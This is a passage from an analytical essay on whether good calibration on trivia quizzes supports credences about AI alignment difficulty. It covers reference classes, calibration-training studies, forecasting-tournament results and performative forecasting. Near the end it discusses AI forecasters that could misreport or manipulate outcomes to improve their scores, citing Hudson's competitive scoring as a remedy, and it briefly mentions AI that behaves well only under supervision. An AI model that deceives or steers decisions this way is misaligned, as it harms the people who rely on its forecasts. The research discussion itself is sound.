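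Earlier predictions about machine learning are a class of questions, so they are closer to what the argument from trivia needs, and they let us check forecasters on their own subject. But most of them are about what AI systems will be able to do, and it isn't obvious how errors in them should change an estimate of how hard alignment is. If someone has kept underestimating AI progress, there may be less time for alignment than they think, or AI may be more help with it. Predictions about alignment itself, such as Hubinger's about pretraining, are more relevant, but there are far fewer of them, and as with Alfred, we have less data the closer the class is to the case.

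Each of these classes shares some features with alignment, but nothing forces us to choose any one of them. People who disagree about alignment also disagree about which features matter. They could average over several classes, but then they would have to agree on the weights.

Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate a related probability, that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a range of more than 1,600-fold. The averages ran from about 0.03% to 4%. For AGI's control over the resources that humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%, so reference classes may narrow the probability more for some outcomes than for others. Freitas Groff concludes that they give a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most of them don't support odds of doom above one half.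 This doesn't give a single number, but anyone who estimates 90% or one in a million needs an argument that goes beyond these classes.

### Whether AI risk has any class at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no reference class exists for existential risk from AI, because it is "an event like no other". They are happy for academics and companies to make such forecasts, but they object to governments using them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine.

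Narayanan and Kapoor add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. A coin toss is at one end of their spectrum, because past tosses are a very reliable guide. For car accidents, which come next, they suggest that the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%. Political events are further along. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI far beyond any of these. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, arguing that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

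This seems right about the listed comparisons, but less convincing for alignment difficulty than for extinction. People have already tried to make AI systems behave as intended, and have sometimes failed. Those cases may be a poor guide to superintelligence, but they are some evidence about whether people can control AI.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments still need to consider how likely it is to happen. The manager also described a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's probability was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February 2022, when commentators still disagreed. The invasion began on 24 February.

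The example shows that a forecast can be useful even when people disagree about the reference class. But there have been many invasions, this question resolved within about ten weeks, and the reply's example was chosen after the answer was known. The invasion question is far from superintelligence on the spectrum that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The reply also imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-supported cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The error somewhat supports using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very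 unlikely".

### The class that tests the forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that evaluating a forecaster also requires a reference class. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They say nobody would take this seriously, because the subject is too different from elections. They think the same is true of existential risk from AI, and conclude that there is no evidence that any forecaster is good at estimating it.

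They add that large errors about rare events may not show up in a forecaster's record. One imaginary forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

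The trillion figure is so large mostly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the luck on all the others would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, with only about 1,000 of them on events that rare. That is still far more than anyone has for existential risks. But the problem affects people choosing between 1% and one in a million, and most credences about alignment difficulty, such as Carlsmith's 40% and Soares's 95%, are much larger.

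The Metaculus employee suggests a class of questions closer to alignment than elections are, namely short-term questions about AI. People have been forecasting these for years, and someone who is constantly surprised by AI progress may deserve less trust when they call it hype. The forecasts can be checked against what happened, and they draw on some of the same knowledge as questions about alignment. But a forecaster could be very good at predicting benchmark scores and still have no idea whether an AI that behaves well under supervision will keep doing so without it.

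If similarity is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then a calibration record on one set of questions should become less useful for judging answers to another as the two sets become less alike. There is no obvious point at which it becomes useless, but for questions as different as trivia and alignment its value may be very small. Nobody can work out how small from the definition of a reference class, but psychologists can at least test the same people on several subjects and measure how quickly their calibration worsens as the subjects become less similar.

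## Whether skill at trivia carries over

Paul may be well calibrated about spleens and canals because of a general habit, such as stopping to ask how he might be wrong. If so, he might use it on other subjects too. Adams and Adams (1961), in *Realism of confidence judgments*, measured how well people's confidence matched their results in tasks such as perception, recall and physical skill. People who trained on a series of tasks also became better calibrated on one they had not practised, though they improved less on it than on the tasks they had practised.

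*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports on much heavier training on a single task. Volunteers answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions, and after each session they spent five to ten minutes discussing their scores and a graph of their calibration. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

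Improvement that fast looks more like a correction than a skill that grows with practice. Someone who learns that their 90% answers are right 75% of the time can start saying 75% instead, without getting better at noticing which answers are likely to be wrong. This will help on another subject only if they are similarly overconfident there.

### Quizzes and eyewitnesses

Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, asked whether a quiz could show how far to trust a confident witness. Their problem resembles the trust claim, because a jury often has no other way to check what the witness saw. Two people spoke to a psychology class for about 25 minutes and gave out a general-knowledge quiz. A few days later, 117 of the students answered questions about the visit, such as the colour of the speaker's shirt. They were overconfident by 16 points on the quiz and by 19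 points on the questions about the visit.

Students who were more overconfident on the quiz tended to be more overconfident as witnesses, but the correlation was weak: 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.17 in a second, which used a film clip. If overconfidence varies equally on both tasks, a student who is 10 points more overconfident than average on the quiz should be about 2 to 3 points more overconfident than average as a witness. Students who gave high confidence on one task also tended to give it on the other, but their accuracy on one was barely related to their accuracy on the other. Much of what carried over may therefore have been a habit of using high or low numbers.

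The second experiment also tested feedback. Before the questions about the film, some of the 96 students learned that they had been overconfident on the quiz, and others learned only that most people are. Students who heard either message averaged 56% confidence and were 6 points overconfident, compared with 69% and 17 points for those who heard neither. The general warning lowered confidence almost as much as the personal one. But the students seem to have lowered their numbers without learning which ones were too high, because the feedback improved neither discrimination nor the calibration score, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence.

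In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, people who received feedback on their confidence over eight sessions of a visual task became better at matching it to their performance, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not practised. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that people's ability to judge their own answers is partly shared between kinds of task and partly specific to each. So there is probably a general skill that training can improve. But these were short laboratory tasks with a similar structure, and judging an argument about future AI systems may have little in common with them.

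### Calibration without knowledge

Even if calibration carried over completely from trivia to alignment, discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, might not. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested two kinds of training on judgements about art history. Giving people feedback on how accurate their judgements were reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination, while teaching them about the art improved discrimination but made them more overconfident. The paper concludes that the two abilities need separate training. If the same is true of questions about alignment, practice on trivia won't help someone tell good arguments from bad ones, and studying the subject may make them too sure of themselves.

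Researchers have found a similar split in language models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model was trained to judge hypotheses in two fields and tested in a third, where its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. The training method also matters. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one way of training models' confidence on trivia lost its advantage over other methods when the questions were biomedical. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a correction learned on one set of questions can work on another if the errors are in the same direction, even if they differ in size. People may not learn as these models do, but that condition seems likely to apply to them too.

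### From general knowledge to petroleum

A small study, *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to testing whether calibration on trivia carries over to a technical subject. The participants were 54 students and recent graduates of the University of Adelaide's petroleum school. They began with 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. For each, they gave a low and a high number and were supposed to be 80% sure that the answer lay between them. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the answer 80% of the time.

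Twenty-five of the participants then received a document that explained overconfidence, showed them their own results and advised them to give wider ranges. The other 29 were controls. Afterwards, everyone answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum, such as how many times stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

The trained group's hit rate on general knowledge rose from 42% to 59%, and they did significantly better than the controls on the second quiz. But the groups didn't differ significantly on the petroleum questions (p = 0.87), which suggests that the training didn't carry over.

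But the trained group's hit rate rose significantly, from 42% on the first quiz to 50% on the petroleum questions (p = 0.02). The petroleum questions don't seem to have been easier, because the controls did no better on them than on general knowledge. By this comparison, about half of the improvement carried over. The two comparisons can differ because the trained group started slightly below the controls, so it could improve and still only match them.

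The comparison with controls would normally be the better guide, but this study was too small to rule out an effect of 8 points. The researchers also matched the groups on the first quiz instead of assigning people at random, then moved two people into the control group because they had failed a short test on the feedback. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was far from complete.

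They suggest that the students may not have realized the lesson applied to their own subject, and that a reminder might have helped. This is mildly encouraging for probabilities about alignment, since anyone who cites trivia to defend a probability about AI has already made the connection. Less encouragingly, 31 of the participants had previously taken a course that taught calibration and were no better calibrated than the rest.

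### Hubbard's course

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training based on trivia, says that about 80% of the people he trains are ideally calibrated after five exercises, and that the skill carries over to real decisions. His main evidence is a test from 1997. He trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a computer industry research company, and gave them 20 predictions to assess, such as whether Intel would release a 300 MHz Pentium by 1 June. The analysts' confidence closely matched how often they were right, while 16 untrained clients of the company were very overconfident.

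This comparison would be much better evidence if Hubbard had chosen at random whom to train. The analysts studied the industry for a living, so they might have been better calibrated than the clients anyway. Everyone also assessed the same 20 predictions, so a few surprising product launches could have made a whole group look overconfident. In *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a reader describes asking Hubbard for published studies on whether practice with trivia improves forecasts of other things, and says Hubbard referred them to his book.

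Kelly and Mandel (2024), who have no connection to Hubbard's company, have since tested the course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The course takes three to four hours and includes six quizzes with feedback. In one exercise, people choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence, and those who prefer the wheel have overstated their confidence.

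Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of large cities and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and improved after it. On the true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident and became more underconfident. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final average was close to zero because overconfidence on the ranges offset underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, was still 19 points after the course.

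People who get better at judging how sure to be should become more confident where they had been too cautious, but the analysts became even less confident. Those who improved most on one task were also no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly just lowered confidence, which they would have missed if they had tested only the ranges. They had no control group, so taking a second test may account for some of the change.

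Newer experiments give little reason to expect more from training. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, in which 610 and 871 people also compared the populations of cities. Feedback on their confidence did not improve their calibration, even on the task they were practising.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images showed a type of white blood cell that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. When they later worked without it, only those who had seen the AI give overcautious probabilities were better calibrated. Probabilities that matched the AI's real accuracy didn't help, apparently because they were nearly as extreme as the novices' own. In the researchers' model, when a typical member of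 the improved group said 95%, the true probability was about 73% before practice and 83% afterwards. The group improved by giving less extreme answers, and gained no clear advantage in telling the cells apart.

The best evidence that general training helps with forecasts comes from *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the effect was small and no earlier study had found anything similar. Still, it shows that some benefit from general exercises can carry over to forecasts of future events, though these events were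 only a few weeks away.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament on threats to humanity covers a much longer period. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

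| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress than expected explains all four, so they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 3. For the same reason, the four results don't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, even though the superforecasters thought all four unlikely.

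Although the experts had an advantage on some questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Forecasters also expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. People who are too pessimistic about one technology can therefore be too optimistic about another, so expecting more progress in general would not have fixed their forecasts.

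The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not give much higher or lower risks than everyone else, so the tournament provides no reason to move towards their estimates.

Short-term accuracy could still carry over to long-term risks even if it has no correlation with how high people's estimates are. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%, the accurate forecasters' estimates are spread evenly from 4% to 6%, and the inaccurate forecasters' estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 9%. The accurate forecasters are better at judging the risk, but both groups average 5%, so there is no correlation. To find out whether accurate forecasters are closer to the truth, the institute would need to know the truth or use a substitute, such as scoring forecasters by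 how well they predict one another.

The tournament could also have missed a real correlation, because a score based on 38 questions is partly luck. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a correlation of 0.2 between skill and estimated risk would appear as 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1. With 169 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero. The next questions, which resolve in 2030, will show whether the people who did well over three years also do well over eight, but not who is right about the risks to 2100.

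### Whether being less sure is an improvement

Defenders of calibration training can accept most of this evidence and still argue that training should usually help, even on a subject as remote from trivia as alignment. They can say that most people are overconfident, that training makes people less confident, and that it is hard to become as underconfident as most people are overconfident. The intelligence analysts are an exception, but they got 80% of the true-or-false questions right before the course. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and few people would call the question about alignment easy.

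The Brier score can be used to work out how overconfident someone must be for lowering their credences to help. If a person lowers a credence from 90% to 75%, the penalty rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 when the proposition is true and falls from 0.81 to about 0.56 when it is false. The change helps on average if fewer than 82.5% of the propositions to which this person gives 90% are true, since 82.5% is halfway between the two credences. Many people's 90% claims about future technology may well be true less often than that, but nobody can check whether this person's claims about alignment are.

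The argument is stronger for a group whose members disagree. Suppose half of the experts give "alignment is hard" a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%. Whatever the answer, half of them will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the other half 0.81, where lower is better, so their average will be 0.41. If they moved to 75% and 25%, that average would fall to about 0.31. So we can know that these experts would score better as a group by being less sure, even if we never learn who is right.

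If a good record on trivia shows only that Paul avoids extreme numbers, it is a reason to take his 75% more seriously than someone else's 99%. But it still doesn't help anyone choose between the optimists and the pessimists, because it is no reason to prefer his 75% to an equally cautious person's 25%.

For credences nearer the middle, it may be unclear what being less sure means. In a two-choice quiz, a person who knows nothing should say 50%, so being less sure means moving towards 50%. Suppose someone gives 40% to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which alignment is essentially unsolvable. Moving halfway to 50% would raise this to 45%. But Anthropic describes three scenarios, and a person who knew nothing might give each a third. Moving halfway to a third would lower the 40% to about 37%. Someone who learned from two-choice questions to be less sure still wouldn't know whether to become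 more or less pessimistic.

The lesson is easier to apply to estimates of how much work alignment will take, because someone can widen a range in both directions without knowing whether the original estimate was too high or too low. The petroleum students' 80% ranges contained the answer only 42% of the time, so the ranges should have been about 2.3 times as wide if the errors followed a bell curve. Someone who is 80% sure that alignment will take between 50,000 and 100,000 person-years, and who is as overconfident as those students, should widen the range to roughly 32,000 to 158,000 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

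## How much of the answer depends on what people do

The number of countries the Nile crosses does not depend on what Paul believes. The third premise of the argument from trivia is that the difficulty of aligning advanced AI is likewise already settled.

Part of the answer is probably already fixed, whatever people do. Any fully specified training run has a definite result, just as a digit of pi has a definite value before anyone calculates it. If a certain method would leave a certain system willing to deceive its developers, that is already true, even if nobody ever tries the method.

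Whether AI turns out well depends both on how hard alignment is and on choices nobody has made yet about which advanced systems to build and how much effort to put into aligning them. Those choices depend partly on what people believe about AI, so a belief can help bring about the outcome it concerns, or prevent it. Beliefs have no such effect on the answer to a trivia question about the Nile. This difference remains even if determinism is true and the present state of the world already fixes what people will choose.

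The long proposition about 2035 is that no developer working within certain limits will build a trustworthy AI researcher by then. This mixes the two parts, because it would be true if alignment is hard, but also if governments banned large training runs in 2027. So a forecaster who gives it 70% may be thinking mostly about politics. To isolate the settled part, we have to ask what would happen if a developer applied these techniques to this system. If no developer ever does, that question may never resolve.

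### The same difficulty, different risks

Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.6 that alignment is easy and 0.4 that it is hard, and that developers can make either a high or a low effort. The table gives an invented probability of failure for each combination of difficulty and effort, and shows what the person's credence in "hard" should be after learning the outcome.

| | Failure if easy | Failure if hard | Overall risk | "Hard" after success | "Hard" after failure |
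|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2% | 30% | 13% | 32% | 91% |
| Low effort | 10% | 80% | 38% | 13% | 84% |

The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.132 with high effort and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38 with low effort. Two people could therefore agree about how hard alignment is and still put the risk at 13% and 38%, because they expect different levels of effort from developers. Someone who is certain that alignment is hard but expects high effort will even put the risk lower, at 30%, than someone who thinks alignment is probably easy but expects low effort, who will put it at 38%.

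How much effort to make still depends on the credence that alignment is hard. High effort lowers the risk by 8 percentage points if alignment is easy and by 50 points if it is hard. With a credence of h in "hard", the expected reduction is 8 + 42h points, which is about 12 points for an optimist at 10% and 46 points for a pessimist at 90%. If high effort is justified only by an expected reduction of more than 20 points, it is justified for anyone whose credence in "hard" is above about 29%.

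A low estimate of the overall risk is no reason to skip the effort if the estimate already assumes that people will make it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and that makes the overall risk from asteroids lower than it would otherwise be. For asteroids, we can at least calculate the risk if nobody does anything. We can't do this for AI, because it exists only if people build it, and getting it to do what users want is part of making a product that sells. A forecaster therefore has to specify how much effort "low effort" means.

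The last two columns show that precaution makes success weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. Success after a low effort lowers the credence in "hard" from 40% to 13%, because a low effort would probably have failed if alignment were hard. Success after a high effort lowers it only to 32%, because a high effort would probably have worked either way. Four or five independent successes with high effort would provide as much evidence as one with low effort. So if developers are careful and nothing goes wrong, optimists and pessimists will still have little evidence about whether the care was necessary.

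Failure is informative in both cases, but nobody would choose to learn about alignment that way, except with small systems that people can contain.

### Credences that affect their own truth

In a 2013 paper on rational belief, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described cases in which a person's credence affects how likely an outcome is. In the case she called Promotion, Alice can't hide how confident she is, and her insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance is also x.

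Alice's credence matches her chance only at 50%. If she were 80% sure, she would know that her chance was 20%, but if she then lowered her credence to 20%, her chance would rise to 80%. Bob has the opposite problem, because any credence he adopts will match his chance. His chance is 30% if he is 30% sure and 90% if he is 90% sure, so he can't use his evidence to choose between them.

Bob's expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if he is 50% sure and zero if he is certain. If he cared only about accuracy, he would have a reason to become certain that he will cross or that he will fall, and it wouldn't matter which. In Greaves's hardest case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is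 there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her squared errors will add up to 2.5. If she could persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, the ten would be certain to come out and she could predict this with no error, so her total would be 1, all from the first child. Greaves saw this as a problem for the view that rational credences are the ones that best serve accuracy.

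Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that this argument confuses a credence with the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Konek and Levinstein think that credences, like the detective's notes, should fit the world as it is, whereas acts should make the world better. Denying that the child exists would be an effective act for someone who wanted only accuracy, but the resulting credence would be irrational because Emily has conclusive evidence that the child exists.

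On this view Alice should be 50% sure and Bob may have any credence at all. That seems right as far as evidence goes. Bob also has an excellent practical reason to be confident, since he wants to reach the other side. But the view has trouble with some cases. Suppose that Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 50%, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she will know that it is badly wrong. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice can't be rational in this case, and they blame her circumstances.

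Alignment could resemble either Promotion or Leap. If worry makes developers more careful, a high credence in disaster makes disaster less likely, just as Alice's confidence makes her promotion less likely. If pessimism leads researchers to give up, it makes disaster more likely. One person's private credence will hardly have either effect, but a probability published by a respected institution might.

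### Correct forecasts as fixed points

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Such a forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, in which case it is called a fixed point. Alice's 50% is a fixed point, and so is every credence Bob could have.

To see how this works for alignment, suppose that an institute publishes a risk of failure, r, and that r is also the chance that developers make a high effort. Using the earlier figures, the true risk is then

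0.132r + 0.38(1 − r) = 0.38 − 0.248r.

If the institute publishes 38%, it frightens some developers into making an effort, and the true risk falls to 29%. If it publishes 13%, it reassures them, and the true risk is 35%. The published number equals the true risk at the fixed point, r = 0.38/1.248, or about 30%. The institute could find this point by publishing a number, working out the resulting risk, publishing that instead, and repeating. Starting from 38%, it would get 28.6%, 30.9% and 30.3%.

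But the institute can get a better expected Brier score by exaggerating the risk a little. If q is the true risk, the expected score is still (r − q)² + q(1 − q), as it was for a quiz. In a quiz the forecaster couldn't change the last term, but here q depends on r. Exaggerating the risk makes failure rarer, and rarer failures are easier to forecast.

| Published risk | True risk | Expected Brier score |
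|---|---|---|
| 13% | 34.8% | 0.274 |
| 30.4% (fixed point) | 30.4% | 0.212 |
| 33.7% (best score) | 29.6% | 0.210 |
| 38% | 28.6% | 0.213 |

The report with the highest expected score is about 34%, which brings the true risk to just under 30%. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives r − q = 0.248(0.5 − r), where r is the report and q is the true risk. The error in the best report is therefore the strength of the forecast's influence (0.248) multiplied by the report's distance from 50% (0.163), or about 4 percentage points. This error doesn't appear in Promotion because Alice's fixed point is exactly 50%, where the formula gives zero.

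Konek and Levinstein's distinction applies here too. Publishing 34% is an act, and a sensible one if the institute wants a good score, but once it has published that figure, it should believe that the risk is just under 30%. The Brier score no longer rewards honesty, although in this example the institute would gain less than 0.002 of a point by misreporting.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under any scoring rule that strictly favours honesty when forecasts have no influence, another report can score better than the fixed point. This can happen even if there is exactly one fixed point and the world responds only weakly to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or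 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, which for the institute is the same 4 points. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

They also found a partial remedy for questions with two possible answers. If the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can be designed to keep the error as small as one likes. This isn't possible with three or more answers. So an institute could use such a rule to forecast "failure" or "no failure", but not to divide its probability between success, a minor accident and a catastrophe.

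Even an honest institute may not know what to publish, since there can be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be correct once published. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. In this example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct forecasts. Publishing 10% and publishing 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score can't be used to choose between them. The choice still matters to the bank's customers, because a run is nine times as likely if the newspaper publishes 90%.

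Whether forecasters gain by exaggerating a risk or understating it depends on how people respond to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers forecasts that pull the true probability towards themselves. For example, a forecast of inflation may raise inflation by making people buy things sooner. If the probability starts at 30% and moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces, the best-scoring report is about 23%. So forecasters score best by exaggerating a risk like the institute's but understating one that grows when people talk about it. Someone who didn't know which kind of risk alignment was wouldn't know which way to correct for the bias.

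Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed fee and fining them if an audit finds that they misreported. This could work for a bank that hides its own figures. It would be difficult for alignment, because an auditor who can't tell whether a forecaster really believed 30% or 34% can't justify a fine.

Trivia quizzes don't test whether someone can handle questions whose answers depend on what people do. Paul has never had to ask what the answer will be once people hear his credence, so his record doesn't show whether he would publish 38%, 34% or 30%.

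### Separate forecasts for separate choices

Sometimes no published number can be correct. Suppose an institute publishes an estimate of the risk, and governments force developers to make a high effort if the estimate is above 25% but otherwise let them make a low one. The true risk is 13% if the estimate is above 25% and 38% if it isn't. A forecaster who wanted a good score would publish a little over 25% and be wrong by about 12 points.

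Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the infections. They propose forecasting the number of infections both with and without distancing. Climate scientists similarly estimate future temperatures for several levels of pollution.

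The institute could likewise publish "13% with high effort and 38% with low effort". These are conditional credences, meaning that each is a credence in failure if developers make a certain effort. Both can be correct whatever governments decide after reading them, but only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by affecting that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when this condition holds.

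Much of the third premise also holds when the probabilities are conditional on effort. The 13% and 38% still depend on what counts as high and low effort, but no longer on which level of effort developers will make. They are about the settled part of the question, so they are closer to credences about the Nile than "there is a 30% risk of failure" is.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions will come true. Suppose one institute puts the risk at 13% with high effort and 38% with low effort, while a rival puts it at 13% and 15%. If developers make a high effort, both institutes will get the same score, and their low-effort forecasts will never be tested. Yet they disagree about what developers most need to know, which is whether high effort lowers the risk by 25 points or by 2. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right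 about the choices that people might actually make after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the rest. An ordinary record of scores can support only the claim that an institute's forecasts are observationally correct.

If developers make different choices, we may see how each choice turns out. That would help us judge how much the choices matter, though careful developers probably differ from careless ones in other ways too.

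Forecasters can also use unscored numbers to mislead. Suppose the risk is 50% with high effort and 95% with low effort. If a forecaster reports this honestly, developers will make the effort, and the forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says the risk is 96% even with high effort, developers won't bother. The forecaster's 95% for low effort then has an expected score of about 0.05, and nobody will find out that the 96% was a lie. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, worries about powerful AI systems that make forecasts, and gives the extreme case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

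Several remedies exist, but most of them suit alignment badly. Boeken and colleagues suggest paying forecasters mainly by how well things turn out for whoever acts on the forecast, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. This works if people can agree on what counts as turning out well, and if the options differ by at least some known amount. Another method estimates how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, but it needs at least two outcomes for every choice. A third has the decision-maker choose at random and gives more weight to the scores for choices that were unlikely. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option just because a random draw picked it. A government seems unlikely to decide at random whether to take precautions with superintelligence.

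Hudson proposes making two forecasters compete instead. Both make conditional forecasts, and each receives their own score minus the other's. If one steers developers towards a more predictable outcome, both scores improve equally, so neither gains. In Hudson's experiments with a simple simulated environment, training AI forecasters to compete removed manipulation that they had already learned. The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is far from true for alignment. The method also removes the reason to lie about the option that isn't chosen, but it gives only a weak reason to be accurate about it, because forecasts for that option still aren't scored.

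### Whether developers can predict themselves

Combining 13% and 38% into one overall risk requires a probability that developers will make a high effort. If that probability is 50%, for example, the overall risk is about 26%. An outsider can estimate the probability from how developers have behaved. It is less clear what probability a chief executive should assign to her own decision while she is still deciding how much effort her company should make.

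Some philosophers hold that a person deciding what to do can't have a meaningful credence about what she will choose. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Others, including James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, reject the view. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words.

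In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by the bets people are willing to make. If someone offers an executive a bet that pays $1,000 if a rival company makes a high effort, the price she would pay for it shows how likely she thinks that is. But if the bet is about her own decision, it adds $1,000 to the rewards for choosing high effort. Her response may then show how much she wants the money, but it can't show how likely she thought she was to choose high effort.

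Rabinowicz replied that this shows only that bets are a poor measure of such credences, and that people may still have them. Liu and Price agree that other models leave room for them. They imagine someone whose phone assistant keeps estimating what its owner will do. We could count its estimates as part of the owner's credences, but this would be a decision about how to use the word "credence". They argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is similar, because Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief and Ramsey didn't. Joyce accepts what Liu and Price think is the important part of Levi's view, that someone making a decision may legitimately ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do.

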